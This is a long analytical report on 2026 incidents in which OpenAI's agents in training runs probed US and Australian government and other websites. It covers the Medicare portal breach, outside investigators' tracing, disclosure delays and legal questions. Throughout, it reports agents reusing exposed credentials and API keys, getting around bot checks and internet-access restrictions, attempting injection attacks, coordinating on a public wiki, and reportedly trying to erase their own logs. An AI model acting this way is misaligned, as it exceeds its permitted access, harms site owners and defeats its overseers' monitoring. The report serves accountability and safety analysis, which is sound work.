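Several headlines went further than the evidence. Moon (2026) used the headline *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, but the summary beneath it says only that the agents "targeted" the sites. Williams also used "infiltrates" in a headline, then wrote that the details were "a lot less dramatic than they initially sound". Williams's headline also blames ChatGPT, OpenAI's public product, for the actions of agents in training and tests.

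Hindi coverage had the same problem. The Indian news outlet Jagran (2026) reported in its headline that the agents broke into US government websites, but its summary describes unusual searches and, in some cases, attempts at unauthorised access. Greenbaum similarly first reports that agents tried to hack the Education Department's site and later, in the same article, that they "were caught hacking into government websites".

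Other wording is misleading in smaller ways. Raw Story's "tampered with" suggests that the agents altered something, but OpenAI found no changes at the SEC and the Education Department found no effect on its site. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) could make American readers think of state governments, although the article is about federal agencies.

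*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) is the most accurate headline because it separates the data the agents obtained from the attack that failed. "Probed", the verb in Associated Press' *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), is also fair. Reuters' headline is correct that the agents accessed public Census data, but it slightly understates what they did because it leaves out that they used someone else's credentials.

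| Agency | What the agents did | Result | Type of conduct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Collected information from SEC.gov and Investor.gov and posted SEC data on a forum | Public data only. OpenAI found no changes or compromise | Unintended use of public data | Huamani and Burke; Reuters; Raw Story |
| Census Bureau | Downloaded data with credentials found online | Data that the Commerce Department says was already public | Unauthorised use of credentials to get public data | Raw Story; Castillo |
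| FBI | Reused exposed API keys on a crime-statistics site | Public crime figures. The agents got around limits on automated visitors | Unauthorised use of credentials to get public data | Nolan |
| Department of Education | Sent more than 200,000 requests, including a basic injection attempt | The attempt failed. The department found no effect on its site or databases | Failed intrusion attempt | Cable and colleagues; Huamani and Burke |
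| White House, Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, CDC, SEC | Sent aggressive requests, sometimes against usage policies | No non-public data found. Some activity may not be OpenAI's | Probing | Cable and colleagues; Huamani and Burke |
| State agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York | Sent aggressive requests, sometimes against usage policies | No non-public data found. Some activity may not be OpenAI's | Probing | Cable and colleagues; Huamani and Burke |

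## How outside investigators traced the agents

Much of what the public knows about the activity on US sites came from people who had no access to OpenAI's logs. OpenAI did let three outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company set the terms of the review and limited it to roughly the week of the July break-in. The review did not cover the June activity on government websites.

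Other investigators worked from traces the agents had left on the public web. The agents had used outside services to get around restrictions on their internet access, and some of those services keep records that anyone can read.

### Traces on a wiki, a link scanner and a web archive

The first large set of traces was on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there in late August, Reuters reported. They had begun looking for agents after the Hugging Face attack. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write on, and its suggestions included early wikis, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog.

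Thousands of agents had used DseWiki to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers then joined the search. By 9 September, researchers had found agents exchanging messages on more than ten other sites, according to Satter and Seetharaman's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

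OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it. The company said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. It has since confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own.

The wiki held the agents' messages to each other. Two other services, urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt, held records of the requests the agents sent to websites. Urlquery.net is a security service that opens a link for a user and reports what happened, and Arquivo.pt is the Portuguese web archive. Their records can include the address an agent requested, the time, and sometimes what the site sent back. For a statistics site, the address alone often shows the year, place and measure requested.

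Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published a dataset of about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. The Transluce team is fairly confident that agents were responsible for the activity from 6 March, when one looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate methods as simpler ones failed. It is less sure about the bursts of searches for theme-park and Thai government data in November. The tactics became more aggressive over those months. The team says the evidence is consistent with the agents having learned them over one or more training runs, but does not prove it.

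They also found three attempts to break into sites that publish data. Agents targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May. They targeted Data USA, which pools US government statistics, on 28 May and the AIHW on 20 and 21 June. Each attempt was small, and none appears to have succeeded.

The AIHW attempt took place more than a day after the Medicare breach, so it cannot be the failed attempt that Information Age places before the breach. Agents evidently targeted the institute at least twice, and kept trying after one of them had broken into the Medicare portal, which adds to OpenAI's account.

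### Linking the activity to OpenAI

A website's operator can usually tell which computer sent a request, but not which company trained the model behind it. If the request passed through an intermediary, the operator may not be able to identify even the agent's computer. Investigators therefore had to compare different sets of traces.

Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the AIHW to the DseWiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing match. Thousands of urlquery requests also used a technique that the team had first seen in March, and this traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Activity by two different companies' agents would be unlikely to collapse on the same day by chance. The team did not make the same direct link for the University of New Mexico.

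*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), by the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, reproduces a wiki message from 21 June in which an agent asked others for the AIHW's exact figures on subsidised medicines in Victorian local government areas. The request is so close to the task in the Medicare run that the two may well have been the same question.

*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) states that Transluce connected the AIHW and Data USA attempts to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This seems to be an error, because Transluce's report connects the attempts to the agents on the wiki, whose activity OpenAI says was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

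The main evidence in the Department of Education case is the "oai" label. Cable and colleagues found that 99.6% of the requests with that label also used the codes needed for the benchmark question about school counsellors. This shows what the agents were working on but not who developed them, since the question is public and any company can test its models on it. The label is better evidence of the developer, though anyone can add text to a request. In the team's published example, the digits after "oai" appear to be the time of the request, so the label was probably added to make each request unique. The letters most likely refer to OpenAI, but only the company's logs could confirm this.

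An agent's persistence or choice of web service is not enough to identify it as OpenAI's, because other developers' models do similar things. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October post by volunteers about models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families. During benchmark runs, these models tried to get around registration and checks for automated visitors at the US Environmental Protection Agency, although the volunteers did not establish that any succeeded. Two other October posts, one about searches of historical newspapers and one about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, give the model and operator as unknown.

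OpenAI announced stricter controls on its unreleased models on 18 August, but Transluce found similar traffic up to 16 September. According to Nolan, there may have been more on 20 September, and the most recent activity seemed to include failed attempts to hack a cryptocurrency exchange and trade on it. If OpenAI's agents were behind this later traffic, the new controls had not worked. But Transluce's direct links are to agents active in May and June, so the September agents could have belonged to someone else. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment on the findings.

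### Asymmetric Security's investigation

Asymmetric Security is a start-up whose founders include people from the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to Smalley (2026) in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. Its team spent 48 hours investigating over the weekend of 26 and 27 September, using only public data. It published initial findings on 28 September and a much more detailed report on 1 October. The records it studied ran from March to 20 September.

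Most of the press repeated the figure from the initial findings, 55 websites belonging to government agencies, businesses and non-profits. Smalley writes that the agents accessed data from all 55, including the sites of the CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. In the detailed report, Majid and colleagues mention those three and the SEC only as sites that agents probed, so 55 is more safely read as the number of sites the agents targeted. Most of the data they collected was public.

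Asymmetric also set out to study "reported rogue OpenAI agent activity", so it seems to have relied on earlier work for the link to OpenAI. Its count does not show whether OpenAI's agents visited all 55 sites.

The agents' original tasks appear to have been ordinary research, possibly as part of an evaluation. Majid and colleagues found searches for health and prescription statistics from the AIHW, trade figures from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, and university statistics from Data USA. Some agents went further and searched Climate Reanalyzer, a climate-data site, for files that its programmers might have left exposed by mistake. The team found no evidence that the agents obtained any.

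The agents got into several staging environments, which are test copies of websites where staff try out changes before publishing them. These belonged to the AIHW, Data USA, UNCTAD and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a health research centre at the University of Washington. Some of the requests returned data. On the AIHW's test site, an agent apparently opened a workbook of monthly prescription figures and calculated averages from it, as one would expect if it were trying to answer a question about medicines.

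As far as Majid and colleagues know, all the data from the test sites was already public. They do not describe the agents bypassing a login or other control to reach it, so there is no evidence that this was a breach. The test sites were still riskier places for an agent to look than the public site. A statistics agency might use a test copy to prepare unreleased figures, and might protect it less carefully because staff do not expect visitors.

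### Whether the agents covered their tracks

Asymmetric's most widely reported finding was that some of the agents' tactics "left records erased or inaccessible", as Majid and colleagues write. Press reports made this effect sound intentional. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI agents obscured hacking activity targeting government websites* (2026) says that the agents erased records or made them inaccessible. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) goes further in its headline, although the article adds that Asymmetric could not tell whether the cover-up was deliberate.

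The agents opened private accounts on urlquery, which kept their searches out of public view, and created temporary email inboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. This does not mean that the agents were trying to hide their activity, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell what they collected from some sites, including those of the AIHW and the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, through which Australia subsidises medicines.

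Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, told the Financial Times it was "possible that the agents were deliberately using these tools to cover their tracks". But the company could not rule out that the agents had simply gone wrong under the constraints of a test, The Express Tribune reports.

Both tools have a fairly mundane explanation. As Smalley notes, an account on a scanning service gives its user more features. Signing up can require an email address for a confirmation message, and an agent without an address could get one from a temporary email service. Such inboxes usually expire whether or not their users want them to. The agents also left thousands of scans in public view and wrote openly on a wiki, which would be odd if they were trying to hide. People caused some of the gaps. An administrator of DseWiki deleted the message about Victorian medicines, and outsiders can read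 it now only because a copy survives.

In late August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their own activity logs during internal tests, according to The Straits Times. This is the best reason to take concealment seriously, but it does not establish why other agents opened accounts on urlquery. On the public evidence, convenience explains the accounts and inboxes at least as well as concealment does. The agents' written reasoning might settle the matter, if OpenAI kept it and publishes it.

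OpenAI's replies did not address this point. It told the Financial Times that it was reviewing "misaligned model activity" and notifying organisations when it identified potential effects on their systems. It repeated to the news agency AFP that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, which may be true, but the dispute is about the rest of the activity.

### What public records leave out

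A saved request is good evidence that someone asked a website for something at a particular time, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that nobody did. Cable and colleagues warn that agents could have succeeded through private scans or without using urlquery.

Transluce's two September reports describe break-in attempts, but none on the Medicare portal. The details of the Medicare breach in *"Rogue" AI Isn't Going Anywhere* (Uren, 2026) come from OpenAI. Someone with only Transluce's evidence could have concluded that every attempt to break into a government site had failed.

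Asymmetric's work is not fully independent confirmation of Transluce's, because both teams used records from urlquery and Arquivo.pt. No outside experts had confirmed Asymmetric's findings when Smalley wrote about them on 1 October. However, the detailed report links to many of the saved requests, and Transluce has released its data, so other researchers can check much of the work.

Outsiders are less able to check what OpenAI says. In September, after researchers reported agents on more websites, the company again said its review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face", according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. OpenAI had already found the Medicare breach by then. The statement may still be true, because the Hugging Face intrusion was much larger, but it gave readers no indication that an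 agent had broken into a government server.

OpenAI was also finding more cases in its own review. By 2 October it had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, compared with the dozens of cases it had acknowledged a week earlier, according to Tek Notícias' *OpenAI já alertou mais de 100 organizações para atividades indevidas* (2026). A notice does not mean that a breach took place. In one of the notices, OpenAI told Australia about another agent's activity on a government site in June, which Rocha (2026), in *Agente da OpenAI volta a infiltrar-se num site do governo australiano*, calls a second intrusion. The site was probably the NSW national parks app, where the agent reportedly accessed only public information.

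## From detection in August to public disclosure in September

OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost eight weeks after it happened, then took another four weeks to tell Services Australia. Albanese told the public two weeks later. The best evidence for this period is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age has arranged into a timeline. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the documents in parliament on 23 November after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator for Western Australia. Because they are government records, they are better evidence of how officials handled OpenAI's warning than of what OpenAI's staff did in August.

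| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 14 September | The team starts checking the flaw and securing the portal | 87 |
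| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Some published counts differ by a day. Novaknown's headline puts 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's notice, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) repeats Albanese's date of 18 June for the breach. That was the date in California; in Australia it was 19 June. OpenAI sent the email on 9 September Californian time, which was 10 September in Australia. The gap is therefore 83 days in either place, and a count of 84 uses the Californian date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

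### The search through past runs

OpenAI began its retrospective review after tracing the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. It had billions of runs to search. A person would need about 1,900 years to check one billion runs at one minute each, so software must have done nearly all of the searching.

Even a filter that flagged one run in a million would have left staff a thousand runs to read for every billion searched. For each one, they would have had to work out whose server the agent had reached, whether it had permission, and what it had taken.

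OpenAI started this search 31 days after the breach. It then took at most about 23 days to find the Medicare run, which its security team had recorded by 12 August at the latest. That is fairly quick for a search of that size. The bigger failure was that nothing had alerted the company in June.

OpenAI says it has fixed this. Smalley and Greig quote the company as saying its current monitoring "would have detected" the Australian activity and triggered an urgent staff review. If so, a similar breach today should be discovered quickly. But OpenAI is describing its own software, and it is easier to show that a monitor detects a known case than to show that it would detect a new one.

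Such a review also works only if the records still exist. Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models' work and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). But Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, could not tell the parliamentary inquiry whether customers had used its models on those systems, citing the company's "zero data retention" policy. OpenAI could find the Medicare run because it was internal and the company had kept a record.

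The review was still under way on 25 September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "extensive and ongoing", according to Huamani and Burke. By 10 October, Bot Mutiny had reported that OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site. The Medicare finding was therefore an early result of a search that was still producing others, which partly explains why OpenAI was slow to act on it.

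### Why OpenAI waited 29 days

OpenAI says it waited to notify the Australian government because it wanted to give a full account and needed time to investigate. According to Smalley and Greig, the company acknowledged in its apology that it should have alerted the government when it first learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August.

Waiting had some advantages. An early warning can be wrong, and news that an AI agent had entered a Medicare server would have caused alarm if OpenAI could not yet say whether the agent had seen patient records. The review was also likely to produce false leads, such as agents that had used a public site normally, and an agency that received a dozen such warnings might not take the next one seriously.

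But while these are reasons to wait a few days for someone to read the record of the run, they hardly justify a month. To send a useful warning, OpenAI needed to know only that an agent had made the server run its commands through the public page. It could have said that it was still investigating and sent the details later. European Union law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator and lets them supply details in stages. That rule did not apply to the Medicare portal, but it shows that an organisation need not delay its first report until it has all the details.

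OpenAI's email to Services Australia was late, incomplete, and wrong about credentials, one of the points that mattered most to the agency's security staff. OpenAI later had to correct it. An agency has less reason to cancel stolen credentials quickly if it believes they are safe.

The flaw was probably still there in the meantime, since Services Australia's team was able to confirm it in mid-September and the first recorded work on securing the portal dates from 14 September, 33 days after OpenAI's internal record. OpenAI knew about the risk during those weeks, but the agency that could have removed it did not. An agent had found the flaw while looking for figures on skin medicines, so a criminal trying to break in might have found it too, though there is no evidence that anyone else did.

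Evidence can also be lost during a delay. Many organisations delete server logs after a set period to save space, so the logs of an intrusion may be gone three months later. Services Australia may have kept its logs for longer, but OpenAI could not have counted on that. Until the agency knew of the intrusion, it had no reason to preserve anything from 19 June.

OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face intrusion a day after its investigators linked it to the company. The intrusion was already in the news, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Services Australia needed a warning more than Hugging Face did, because it did not know that anything was wrong, but it waited 29 days for one.

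Anthropic has also been criticised for slow detection and reporting. Bot Mutiny reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Outside pressure, rather than the end of the investigation, may have determined when OpenAI sent its email. The email went out at 9.42 am California time on 9 September, the same day as Nolan's report on the agents that researchers had found on other websites. OpenAI may have wanted to reach Services Australia before the researchers did. But nothing in the public record connects the two events, and by September there was so much news about OpenAI's agents that almost any date would have been close to some of it.

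### An email to a public inbox

The email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. OpenAI had sent it to the agency's address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The company called the matter a "security vulnerability", briefly described what the agent had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public inbox. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) mentioned the inbox in its headline, and Smalley and Greig report that he complained the email was the only notice OpenAI gave.

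Agencies set up inboxes of this kind for reporting flaws because researchers who notice a weakness in a website often don't know whom to contact, and the specialists who read the inbox are best able to fix it. The address would have been a sensible choice if OpenAI had only noticed the flaw.

However, OpenAI was reporting an intrusion as well as a flaw. A written message can be enough to report a flaw, but someone who has been inside a server ought to contact its owner directly. The owner has to find out what the intruder read, what they left behind and whether they can return, and that takes investigators and managers as well as the person who fixes the flaw.

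OpenAI could also have used several routes at once. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for national cyber defence, has a 24-hour phone line for reporting incidents. A company of OpenAI's size could also have had a senior executive call the head of Services Australia on the same day. OpenAI has since accepted the point, at least in principle. At the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon promised that it would notify any other affected parties "promptly and directly", according to Bot Mutiny.

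Even so, the choice of inbox did less harm than OpenAI's 29-day wait before writing to it. The prime minister's office found out nine days later, and the inbox caused only part of that delay.

### Nine days inside the government

Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, 35 and a half hours after OpenAI sent it, during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. A daily check should normally find a message within about 24 hours, so either nobody checked on Thursday or somebody missed it. Services Australia invites the public to report security problems and is responsible for reading those reports, so it can't blame OpenAI for this part of the delay.

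The team began assessing the email on Friday afternoon. Information Age reports no further activity until Monday 14 September, when staff began "initial validation" to check whether the flaw was real. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, alerted other technology executives to "a potential vulnerability". Work to secure the portal was under way the same day. Analysts at the agency's 24-hour Cyber Security Operation Centre continued investigating overnight. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to see whether they can get in.

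It was reasonable to check the email first, because public inboxes attract hoaxes and mistaken reports. A claim that an OpenAI model had broken into a Medicare site would have looked odd, and the message could have been a criminal's attempt to trick staff into replying. The delay over the weekend is harder to defend, because the agency had people on duty throughout. The sender had also offered evidence, and staff could have called OpenAI using its published contact details and found out within hours whether the company had sent the email.

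McDonald's wording suggests that the inbox influenced how staff saw the problem. OpenAI had told them that a model had already used the flaw to read files and write one, but on Monday they were still looking into a "potential vulnerability", the kind of problem people normally report to that address. The response might have been quicker if OpenAI had sent the same facts to an incident team and labelled the message as an intrusion.

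The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until about 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw about four days earlier. That four-day delay is the weakest part of the government's record, because the report could no longer be treated as a possible hoax.

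The specialists' wait mattered more than the prime minister's. The coordinator's job is to bring agencies together in a serious cyber incident, and the AI Safety Institute was the obvious place to ask how an agent might behave on a server. OpenAI's agents had also been on other Australian government sites, and the specialists could have asked the company about this straight away.

### Judging both sides by the same standard

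Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Marles called the delay in reporting it utterly unacceptable, Xinhua reports. The Australian government then took 14 days to tell the public, so it is fair to ask whether it met the standard it applied to OpenAI.

A reasonable standard is that anyone with credible early findings should promptly pass them to the people who can act on them, and fill in the details later. OpenAI has more or less accepted this by saying it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. By that standard, OpenAI failed for most of the 29 days. Services Australia also failed, for four to nine days, depending on how long one allows for checking a strange email.

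While OpenAI waited to report the access, the portal's owner could not fix the flaw, preserve its logs or look for signs of other intruders. Services Australia then waited to tell the rest of the government, but its own staff were working on the portal during that time. The government also started with less information than OpenAI, which had a record of the run on its own systems. Services Australia had only an unexpected email from the company.

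Australians could have done little with the news in September. The agent is not known to have reached anyone's personal information, so nobody needed to change a password or watch a bank account. An announcement before the agency had secured the portal might also have drawn attackers to it. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret for weeks so that the owner can repair it before attackers learn of it.

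That custom reasonably excuses the government's silence for part of the 14 days, and OpenAI's for not publishing the details itself after 10 September. It does not excuse OpenAI's silence before then, because secrecy is meant to give a flaw's owner time to fix it, and the owner did not yet know about the flaw.

The final delay, from about 19 to 24 September, is harder to judge. Ministers had to establish what they knew and decide how to respond, and five days is not long for that. Albanese announced a taskforce along with the breach, so officials had evidently spent some of that time preparing it. But preparing a response is a weaker reason for secrecy than repairing a server. Other organisations that publish statistics online might have checked their own portals sooner if they had known what agents were doing.

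### Who would publish first

The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the Australian government was ready. They had some reason to worry, because in mid-September OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, along with a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases, according to Huamani and Burke. OpenAI had just promised to disclose more, so it might well have disclosed this breach too.

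Some of the worry was presumably political, since no government wants to learn of a break-in at its own agency from the news, or appear to have learned of it that way. But the order of announcements also affected what the public would hear. OpenAI's first public description of the data, given after Albanese had spoken, was milder than its email to Services Australia. If OpenAI had made the first announcement, the public would have had only the milder description, and few people outside the government could have challenged it.

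Albanese made the breach public before OpenAI did. He announced it in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly, on the evening of Wednesday 23 September, which was already Thursday in Australia.

OpenAI replied that it had notified Australian officials after discovering the activity (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). This was true but left out the 29-day delay between discovery and notice, which the prime minister was criticising. A reader who did not know the dates would probably have assumed that OpenAI notified officials soon after the discovery.

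According to an unconfirmed report, Altman met Marles in September without mentioning the breach. Marles did not refer to a meeting in the remarks that Xinhua carried. If they met before 10 September, Altman would have kept quiet about a breach that nobody in the Australian government knew about. Later in the month, he could have assumed that officials had told Marles, although for most of that time the prime minister's own office had not been told.

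### Notice to the US agencies

It is unclear when OpenAI told the SEC and the Census Bureau what its agents had done on their sites. In its public disclosure on 25 September, OpenAI said only that it was notifying organisations that might be affected. No equivalent of the Australian emails is public, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI knew about the US activity before it told anyone.

Several things probably prompted the disclosure. Albanese had announced the Medicare breach less than two days earlier, and reporters were bound to ask whether something similar had happened in the United States. According to Mark, The New York Times was the first to report the US incidents. Huamani and Burke report that Transluce had also found data on the open web that gave new details of the agents' activity on US government sites, and had told OpenAI about it.

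Transluce described some of that activity as "previously identified", so someone involved already knew about at least part of it. This leaves open whether OpenAI had found it through its own review and, if so, when. It seems clear that by 25 September the company could no longer expect the matter to stay private, because outsiders had the evidence and newspapers knew about it.

Transluce, not OpenAI, disclosed the failed attack on the Department of Education's site, 100 days after it took place. The department said on the day of the disclosure that it had found no effect on its systems. It may have been warned beforehand or have checked when reporters called.

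OpenAI says a notice may simply tell an organisation about a weakness or design problem in its site. That is a sensible reason to send notices widely, and the SEC could fairly expect one even though the agents had read only public pages on its site.

The contrast with the Medicare case is still awkward for OpenAI. Within two days of Albanese's announcement, the company publicly described its agents reading public SEC filings. By then it had known for at least six weeks that an agent had broken into a government server, but had not published that. The need to let Services Australia repair the portal explains some of the difference, but only from 10 September, when OpenAI first told the agency about the problem.

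## How the Australian government responded

By December 2026 the Australian government had reviewed its own handling of the Medicare breach and promised a law to regulate companies like OpenAI. It had not said whether it thought OpenAI had committed a crime.

### Albanese's statements

When Albanese announced the breach from New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), he said he had already spoken to Altman to express "Australia's extreme concern", ABC News reported. Albanese objected to how long OpenAI had taken to notify the government and to how it had done so. Altman was also in New York that day to brief the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI.

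He was more careful about the other three sites, saying in Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) that they "may be impacted" but that "we're not confirming that that occurred". That answer has held up better than Marles's claim the same day that the agents had used the sites normally.

Albanese also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

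His tone softened after OpenAI's apology. On 29 September he told reporters that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), but he did not withdraw his complaint about its earlier conduct. On 10 November he again called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he described its direct implications as minor. The government also had a practical reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because the company held the only full record of what its agent had done.

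### The taskforce and the rapid review

The government set up a taskforce and a "rapid review". It has not published separate findings from the taskforce, so the review is the main evidence of what officials concluded. OpenAI announced its own Australian task force with its apology, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review. It worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, which it released on 24 September, asked for recommendations on five subjects:

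- what AI companies and others should have to report, to whom, and how serious an incident must be
- how federal agencies share information and escalate an incident
- what AI companies owe the government during an incident
- whether existing laws, penalties and enforcement are enough to deter such incidents
- how agencies can protect their systems against AI

The review's terms set no deadline. The government released its 18 recommendations 47 days later, on 10 November, and said it had accepted all of them and begun to carry them out. It withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The department has since published the report.

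The review was not independent. Services Australia helped to review its own response, and the department that led the review serves the prime minister, who had already publicly blamed OpenAI. This does not make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at those about the government.

### What the review found

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that OpenAI disclosed the breach too late and inadequately, but has cooperated constructively since. It also concludes that federal procedures work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so the government did not consider the wider policy questions early. The review therefore recommends faster information sharing between technical agencies, the National Cyber Security Coordinator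 and others.

That explanation is only partly convincing. Novelty may explain why security staff did not immediately see the intrusion as a matter for the prime minister or the AI Safety Institute, but not why the email went unread or why the coordinator waited after staff had confirmed the flaw. Security teams' procedures for intrusions do not depend on whether the intruder is a criminal or a research model. The review's executive summary does not discuss the inbox or explain why nothing detected the agent in June.

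Marles gave a more flattering account, saying that the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place" and that Australians should feel enormous confidence. The executive summary says that existing security fundamentals remain essential, but it also describes gaps that the government needs to close. It warns that more incidents are likely and that AI will substantially worsen the threats agencies face.

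The review recommends that agencies reduce old technology in their own systems, limit what they connect to the internet, move data into secure central environments and use more AI to defend them. Services Australia can't simply disconnect its statistics portal, which has to be online to be useful, but it could keep the published figures on a server that holds little else. An agent that broke into that server would find mostly tables it could have downloaded anyway. A few well-defended central systems are easier to watch than many neglected ones, but a successful break-in could expose more data.

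The case for using AI in cyber defence became stronger during the review. Information Age reports that in October, security researchers overseas used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and the government had to take several websites down and patch them urgently. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said in November that the government should be able to find such vulnerabilities "before others do".

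The government has not announced any change to the inbox that received OpenAI's email. The review recommends that the government explore ways to support timely reporting of AI incidents by AI companies. However, a law requiring OpenAI to report within hours would achieve little if the inbox were still checked only once a day.

### Could OpenAI be prosecuted?

Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The terms of reference are narrower, covering whether Australia's offences and penalties are adequate in general but not whether OpenAI committed an offence.

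The most relevant offence is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, under section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code. The section is in Part 10.7, which covers computer crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person caused the access or modification, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised.

#### Causing access to restricted data

An AI model is not a legal person, so the defendant would have to be OpenAI or someone who worked there. Under Part 10.7, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. OpenAI trained the model, gave it the question and the tools, and started the run, so a prosecutor would probably have little trouble proving causation.

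Data held in a computer is restricted if an access control system limits access to it. The aggregate statistics on the Medicare portal are not restricted, because the portal makes them available to everyone. The internal files probably are, since the server was set up to show the public only the reporting pages. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agent faced no login and that the server carried out whatever instructions it received. But every successful intruder finds some gap in a system's controls, and if a gap meant that there was no control, the offence would never cover a successful intrusion.

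Writing the test file could also come under the same offence, even though it seems to have done no damage, because the Code counts adding to the data in a computer as a modification.

#### Intention and knowledge

Intent would be much harder for the prosecution to prove. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. OpenAI asked its model for a spending figure and says it expected an answer from published statistics. There is no evidence that anyone at the company wanted the portal's internal files or expected the model to take them.

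Showing that OpenAI knew something might go wrong would not prove intent. Someone who lets a bad-tempered dog off its lead in a park may know that it could bite a child without intending it to. The Code calls it recklessness when someone is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without justification. OpenAI may have been reckless, since one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. But that doesn't mean OpenAI knew an agent would break into a government server.

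The prosecution must also show that the defendant knew at the time that the access was unauthorised. There is no sign that any of OpenAI's staff knew about the breach on 19 June, and what they learned in August does not meet this requirement. The offence therefore does not cover OpenAI's delay in telling ministers, the part of its conduct that angered them most.

The model may have partly understood what it was doing, as some agents did during the Hugging Face intrusion. If the Medicare agent wrote in its reasoning that it lacked permission, that would be awkward for OpenAI but would not obviously help a prosecutor, because the Code deals with what people and companies know. The same text could still be useful as evidence about OpenAI if it showed that earlier agents had behaved this way and that staff had read about it.

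A more serious offence in the same part of the Code covers unauthorised changes that impair data, and carries up to ten years in prison. Recklessness about the damage is enough. But the defendant still has to know that the change was unauthorised, and there is no evidence of damage.

#### How the Code attributes fault to a company

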